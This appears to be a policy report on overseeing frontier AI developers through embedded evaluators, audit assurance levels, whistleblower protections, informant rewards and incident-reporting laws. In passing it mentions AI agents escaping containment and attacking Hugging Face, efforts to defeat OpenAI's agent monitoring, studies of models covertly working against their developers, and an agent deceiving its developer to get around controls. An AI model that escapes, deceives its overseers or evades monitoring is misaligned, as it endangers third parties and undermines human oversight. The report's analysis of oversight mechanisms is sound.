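Documents help most when an inspector can compare the public version with the internal one and tell whether the public one misleads. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The company gave METR an unredacted copy, a draft critique by an internal team, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic volunteered this material, and a developer trying to hide a bad result could leave that result out.

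Outsiders who can only query a model learn about the model but very little about the company. If a developer skips a required test and the model turns out to be harmless, querying it will not reveal the violation. Testers also tend to have little time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records a case in which the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks.

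Logs are records that computer systems make automatically, so they can show events that nobody at the company noticed or wished to write down. Their volume makes them difficult to analyze. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who looked into the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

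Inspectors can also test the system meant to monitor the logs. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities without waiting for an agent to exploit them.

In interviews, employees can tell an inspector where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An engineer may know, for example, that the team had only one afternoon for a test that appears in the company's records. Interviews are probably the best way for an inspector to check how much effort went into a test.

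A permanent presence gives an inspector all of these kinds of access and more time to use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents, because the AI Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which isn't true of agents. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that the dangerous decisions are often about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. He wants a few outsiders in each company at all times, reading its internal messages and logs and asking to speak to executives. The nearest thing so far to an industry-wide check of this kind covered only a single month. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally.

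### How much an audit can rule out

Access of this depth has mostly come from agreements between developers and auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any audit that uses non-public information. Two audits with the same favourable conclusion may therefore deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference.

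- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the risks of the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
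- At AAL-3, auditors take still less on trust and look across the company's systems, procedures and risks. The necessary methods do not yet exist.
- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. This is not yet feasible either.

Inspectors and auditors can see more evidence at higher levels of access. This can include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of management meetings, managers' decisions, and interviews with staff.

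An AAL-1 audit might well catch a false statement about how a model behaves, since the auditors can test the model. It would be less likely to catch uncontained internal agents, because that weakness is in the company's network rather than the product, and an AAL-2 audit is better suited to finding it. A developer that falsifies its test records could still get past an AAL-2 audit, so for the most deliberate violations the proposal depends on methods that researchers have not yet developed.

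Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also recommend extra reviews after a release or a serious incident.

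Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If the records survive, an annual audit can reveal a skipped test months later, but by then the public may have been using the model for most of a year. An annual audit is also a poor way to find a gap in containment that lasts only a few weeks.

California has addressed who should do the auditing. AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers under a public mandate. Leicht noted in 2026 that California had just joined the few states to adopt this approach.

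The only federal arrangement is the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers committed in the accord to independent external auditors. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) quotes its wording, under which companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This wording lets the developer choose the auditor, the questions and the evidence.

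### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. By December the two companies had made rather different arrangements.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators work under more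 restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. The table compares the terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Staff or duration | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
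| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Not announced | Covers one run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
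| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the access that developers give outside assessors is valuable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, the unedited reasoning that models write before answering, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. But Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

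The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. These evaluators would therefore discover a skipped test only by chance. They are better placed to notice agents bypassing safeguards. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to report on incidents and company practices, which could in principle expose all four violations.

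Developers object to wider access mainly because of trade secrets and security. An evaluator might take a training method to a rival, or a thief might steal it from the evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

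Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. A developer could let a few members of the audit team read its most sensitive files on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This seems a good answer to the worry about leaks, and it suggests that secrecy is a better reason to restrict what auditors publish than to restrict what they see. Some disputes would remain, because the details of a training run may be both a valuable secret and the evidence that the run was unsafe.

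There is also a shortage of people who can do the work. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security vendor Suzu Labs responded that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right that six people can check only a sample of the developer's work, but this can still deter violations if the developer can't predict what they will read.

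Governments have even fewer specialists, which is one reason Leicht wants them to give the job to outside organisations, though he concedes that the field is still too small. METR, which he considers the closest to a complete evaluator, takes part in both companies' programmes. If a regulator relied on METR to evaluate every developer, METR's blind spots would affect every evaluation.

People who share an office with a developer's staff may also come to see things as the developer does. Leicht accepts that the familiarity that helps evaluators have honest conversations also makes them less willing to be hostile. He thinks the danger is greater while developers can choose their evaluators, and that evaluators could be tougher if the government required their presence. Rotating evaluators would also help. These measures would not remove the social pressure, which he calls an open problem, so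 a government has to keep enough experts of its own to check the evaluators.

Payment raises a similar worry. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays directly for Faculty's work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer.

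An auditor who hopes for a renewed contract has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in India found that pollution auditors reported more honestly once the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. Until something like that exists, unpaid evaluators are more credible, but they depend on donors, so they can't easily grow to the size Krell has in mind.

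Even an independent evaluator may not be able to tell a regulator what it finds. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will get a version from which OpenAI may have removed confidential information. An official who reads only the public version might never learn of a violation involving an internal model.

Conversations with staff are the most tightly controlled part of the OpenAI programme. NPR reports that if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, although Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people. Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Checking these remarks is sensible because employees can be mistaken, but under these rules an engineer who wants to mention a skipped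 test would have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

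## What makes an employee report unsafe conduct to a regulator?

An engineer who is afraid to talk to an outside evaluator can still go to a regulator, and the law may protect her if she does. She first has to notice that something is wrong and judge whether it breaks a law. She will often raise the problem with her managers before going outside the company, and she risks her job at every stage. Employees who give up before reporting to a regulator usually leave no public record, so most of the evidence comes from those who did report.

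### Thirty people who did report

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields for each case, covering the whistleblower, the wrongdoing, who was told and what happened to the whistleblower. Some results are ranges because the sources didn't answer every question for every case.

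At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and only 13% sought anonymity. At least 87% seem to have had a moral motive, while 27% had a financial one and at least a third bore a grudge. (Many had several motives at once.)

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample leans heavily towards successful and famous cases. Everyone in it made a report that had some effect, so the figures can't show how these people differ from colleagues who kept quiet. The 13% is probably too low, because anonymous informants seldom become famous. Even in an unbiased sample of 30, a result of 13% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

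The bias may make the retaliation figure higher than the rate among ordinary whistleblowers, because a dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet correction. The sample also leaves out employees who stayed silent because they feared retaliation, so it can't measure how many reports that fear prevents.

### Noticing a violation and judging whether it is one

About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and at least 90% of all the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. Junior staff may see only part of the wrongdoing. At a frontier developer, the person who notices unusual network traffic may not know what the company has promised about containment.

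The wrongdoing was still going on in 80% of the cases. Where Beri and Baker could establish an end date, it had typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report, inside or outside the organisation, within a year of discovering the problem. That is soon enough to stop a long-running fraud, but it may be too late at an AI developer, because an agent can escape within hours and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone reports it.

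Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model without a test. Whether this breaks California's SB 53 depends on the company's safety framework, and she may find, as the Midas Project did, that the wording is ambiguous. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects her even if she is wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a breach of the law. But she may want more certainty when her career is at stake, so Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office should advise people on whether they have reasonable cause before they report.

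An employee has less legal protection if the conduct she reports is dangerous but lawful. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

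Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) recounts a report that OpenAI's leaders rushed GPT-4 Omni's safety testing to meet a May deadline, despite employees' concerns and an earlier pledge to the White House. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The pledge was voluntary, so even if the report was accurate, breaking it would not in itself have been illegal. A law that protects only reports of illegality would therefore not clearly have covered an employee who told a regulator.

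SB 53 makes some broken promises illegal, so what employees can report as a violation depends partly on what their company promised. If a company promises ten tests and skips one, its employees have a violation to report. Employees at a company with a more dangerous model may have nothing to report if it promised only two tests and ran both.

The objection to protecting reports of lawful conduct is that engineers often disagree about safety, and a broad law could protect any engineer who lost an argument and then disclosed trade secrets. Legislators could meet much of this objection by protecting such reports only when they go to an authority that keeps them confidential. An engineer could then tell the regulator that a lawful design worried her without revealing anything to the company's competitors.

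### Telling managers first

Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Reporting internally first makes sense when a manager may fix the problem, but it also warns a manager who would rather hide it.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes how two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They warned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

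Outsiders didn't hear about these warnings until later. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a congressional letter which says that OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to questions from Representative Greg Casar. When an employee reports only to management, management decides whether an overseer finds out.

SB 53 tries to make internal reports harder to ignore. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the person who reported every month and send a summary every quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom the report implicates. The state doesn't receive these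 summaries automatically. They may be most useful to a regulator as a written record, which an investigator can demand later to establish what the directors knew.

### Where the employee can go

If the engineer decides to go outside, her protection depends on where she works, what her job is and what she reports.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of law | In force |
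| SB 53's whistleblower provisions | Mainly employees responsible for critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger, even if lawful, or a breach of SB 53 | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants | A suspected breach of the AI Act | In force |
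| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | A breach of federal AI law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Pending on 5 November 2026 |

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, officer or board member. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excluded contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The newspaper compared the amended bill with US aviation, car and railway laws, which protect both contractors and employees and cover any safety hazard.

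Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the newspaper that if too many people qualify, the number who might use the protection unfairly "goes really high". He also said developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

SB 53 is also broader than the newspaper suggests. The newspaper says the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers. All employees are protected when they report a breach of SB 53 itself, even if no harm has occurred, which fits with Section 1102.5. Only "covered employees", those with the safety duties quoted above, are protected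 when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

Under the act, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger. This is a much lower standard than proof that a catastrophe is coming, which one critic told the newspaper would require a crystal ball. The more serious gaps are lawful dangers that fall short of a catastrophe, and catastrophic dangers that employees discover outside their own jobs. A product designer who learns that internal agents can reach the internet, for example, may not count as a covered employee. LawAI considers the limits of this coverage ambiguous, and employees who are unsure whether they are covered may well keep quiet.

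It is also unclear what an employee could win in court after losing her job. Greenberg Traurig says covered employees can sue for damages, a court order and their lawyers' fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts long and expensive litigation over the available relief.

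Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Under the directive, an employee can go straight to an authority without telling the company first, and if the company then treats her badly, it has to show that it had a reason other than her report. The AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send follow-up questions without learning who the informant is. Protection from retaliation comes from the national laws of member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco can use the tool but probably can't rely on the protection.

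New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, did not create a special rule for AI employees. The state relies on the general law in the table, which protects employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law and isn't catastrophic. In 2026, the state's attorney general opened a portal for AI whistleblowers, which makes reporting easier but doesn't extend their legal protection.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would fill SB 53's largest gaps by covering contractors and employees in any job.

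Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that a broader House proposal, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, also included whistleblower protections. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September, and that Obernolte then hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. The package would also replace state frontier safety laws for at least three years, so employees in California might gain a federal protection but lose part of a state one.

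### Contracts, equity and the cost of speaking

Among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, 27% to 37% were harassed, 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly and at least 13% received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half and helped those of 17% to 30%. At least 47% had faced social pressure not to report, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act.

AI developers' contracts can also make it expensive for employees to speak out. Sayidali and colleagues recount that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it.

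In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegal. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the EU directive overrides agreements that waive its protections.

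An unenforceable clause can still silence someone who doesn't know it is unenforceable or can't afford a lawyer to challenge it. SB 53 doesn't address companies taking back equity, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Equity also discourages reporting even without a clause, because an employee whose savings are mostly company shares loses money if her report lowers the company's value.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

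On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 1 September, a news article claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to chat with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had brought him in to help examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack. He denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

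In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the three fired safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

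The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ.

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and he answers that "talking to METR was my job", according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.
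- Balesni had written a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says the company told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
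- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, she says, and reported it at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

No outsider can tell from this which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the three can't disprove an accusation whose details they say they never received. Constantin reports that on 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what information the researchers had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the case shows the weakness of voluntary oversight, under which a company shares only what it wants to. Koch works with AI whistleblowers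 and is not neutral, but OpenAI's silence about the evidence fits the argument.

The researchers' work in this case was also far from what whistleblower laws usually protect. No published account describes them reporting a violation to a regulator. California's laws protect reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but neither lists a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient. The researchers' internal warnings might qualify, but they concerned model designs that no law clearly forbids, so the researchers would probably have to rely on SB 53's provision on catastrophic danger.

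They would also have to show that the warnings contributed to the dismissals, which is difficult when an employer gives a different reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dispute of this kind, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed.

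Anonymity would help an employee avoid such disputes, but only if enough people could have sent the report. When four people know about a skipped test, the company may guess which of them reported it. If the regulator also inspects at random, the company can't be sure that an inspection was prompted by a report.

### Should a regulator pay informants?

None of the laws in the table provides for paying informants. The SEC's whistleblower programme pays them 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker recommend a similar programme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage.

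The simplest argument in favour is that reporting is expensive for the person who does it. An employee who weighs up the average result will report if

m + q × s × F > r × L

where m is the value she places on doing the right thing, q is the chance that her report leads to a fine, s is her share of it, F is the fine, r is the chance of retaliation and L is what retaliation would cost her.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee who reports her company has a 60% chance of losing $2 million in pay and equity, so reporting costs her $1.2 million on average. If her report has a 25% chance of success and she would receive 30% of the fine, the fine must be at least $16 million for the reward by itself to cover her expected loss. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make the reward worth only $75,000 to her on average. If better protection cut the chance of retaliation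 to 10%, her expected loss would fall by $1 million, over 13 times the value of the reward. California would therefore gain far more from protecting informants than from paying them, unless it also raised its fines. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a fine of $600 million would make the same 30% share worth $45 million on average.

The evidence that rewards increase reporting is encouraging but indirect. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low share with a financial motive is weak evidence of how rewards would affect reporting. Beri and Baker also report that the SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though the SEC might have found some of those violations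 without paying anyone.

Rewards also attract false reports. In the earlier invented example, an engineer reported 60% of the releases that broke a safety duty and 3% of those that didn't. Suppose a reward raises these figures to 80% and 15%. If ten of every hundred releases break a duty, the regulator learns of eight violations instead of six, but it receives more than 21 reports in total instead of about nine. The chance that any one report is true falls from 69% to 37%.

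The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures cited by Beri and Baker. That is about one award for every 530 tips, although many awards are for tips from earlier years. The SEC said two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Beri and Baker point out that false tips weaken compliance only if they lead to penalties. But staff still have to read them, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is too small for the job. An AI regulator would also need staff who could tell a real containment failure from a misunderstanding.

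Another objection is that money may displace the moral motives that nearly all of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have had. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting and think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. A reward may also tempt an informant to delay reporting while the violation and the likely fine grow, which would be especially bad if the violation could cause a catastrophe. A regulator could reduce the award for any unreasonable delay.

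An employee's reward has to be smaller than the company's fine. Otherwise, the two could break the law together, report it, and share the difference. Auditors may need smaller rewards or none, because finding violations is already their job. Beri and Baker also warn that a very generous reward programme could give companies an argument for resisting audits, so they suggest that governments might introduce it gradually.

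### A formal tip or a public resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His resignation came days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and drew lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing the most advanced AI research, although they were under other pressure too.

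A public resignation gives a regulator political support for acting, which a confidential tip can't do. It is also harder to ignore, because officials can leave a tip unread but may have to explain why nobody followed up a widely reported warning. And it identifies a witness whom investigators can interview. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, someone who gives up a well-paid job is more credible than someone who risks nothing, though a sincere person can still be wrong.

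Other employees have spoken publicly without resigning. Jasmine Wang, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. A petition that large spreads the risk of retaliation. A regulator can learn from it that concern is common, but not which company skipped which test.

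A tip to a regulator can include the test result, the date and the names of those who approved the release. Confidentiality agreements usually keep such details out of a resignation letter, but the law often allows employees to give them to an authority. The informant can also stay at the company, answer further questions and report whether the problem continues, while the company has no reason to start cleaning up its records. Someone who resigns publicly loses that access and alerts the company. An employee who wants to both report and resign publicly will therefore usually help an investigation more by sending the tip first and resigning after the regulator has had time to secure the evidence.

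## What do incident reports from developers, users and outsiders reveal?

Incident reports describe cases in which a model harmed someone or nearly did, whereas employees can tell a regulator what a company decided in private. Anyone who notices an incident can report it, but a customer or victim often knows only that something went wrong. A developer that reports its own incident may be able to explain it, and its report also identifies the company involved. Several new laws therefore require developers to report serious incidents.

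### How a reporting system works

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to handle orders, and the agent deletes a hospital's standing order for medicines. Gailmard and colleagues list what the designers of a reporting system must settle in advance. They must define which events count, and decide who has to report and who is only allowed to. In this case, the hospital saw the harm, the wholesaler has the agent's logs, and the model's developer may not have heard about it. The designers must also set a deadline, choose an authority to receive reports, establish penalties for not reporting or protections for those who do, and make rules about who sees the information and how they use it.

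*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries. It groups the design choices under seven headings, one of which, the system's purpose, affects most of the others. A system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies to account for them. Few systems do both, because people are less likely to report mistakes if they expect a fine.

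The usual model for learning from incident reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The aviation regulator handed the system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim see a similar risk of low participation in AI, where developers compete hard, share little technical information and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

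California's reporting system mixes learning from incidents with enforcement. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't sue them. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that either this office or the attorney general, the official who can sue, may pass the reports on, for example to the Legislature or the federal government. A developer therefore can't assume that only people who want to learn from a candid report will read it.

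### What three laws require

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, Article 55 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
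| What they must report | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception by models | Largely the same as California | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
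| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting incidents under Article 55. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for most other serious harms. The deadlines all depend on what the developer knows, so a company that takes six weeks to work out that its own agent caused an incident can argue that it reported on time.

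The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under California's SB 53, a developer might not have to report an agent that escaped from a test, broke into another company and copied its passwords, if nobody was injured. The law counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, but that presumably means a disaster with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The escape could then be reportable only under the provision on deception, which has three conditions that a lawyer could contest: the agent deceived its developer to get around controls, this materially raised catastrophic risk, and it happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

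In the EU, whether a developer must report copied passwords depends on how one reads "serious incident". The AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms in the table. On a narrow reading, the passwords don't qualify until someone uses them to do serious damage. On a broader reading, which stresses "indirectly", the theft could already qualify because it infringed data protection rights. The code of practice supports the broader reading, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's list doesn't mention such breaches, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could deny that it must report the theft.

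The Act's definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. It is therefore unclear whether Article 55 covers incidents in products that other companies have built on a model. If the specialists who doubt that the Act covers escaped test agents are right, Article 55 might not apply to the break-in either.

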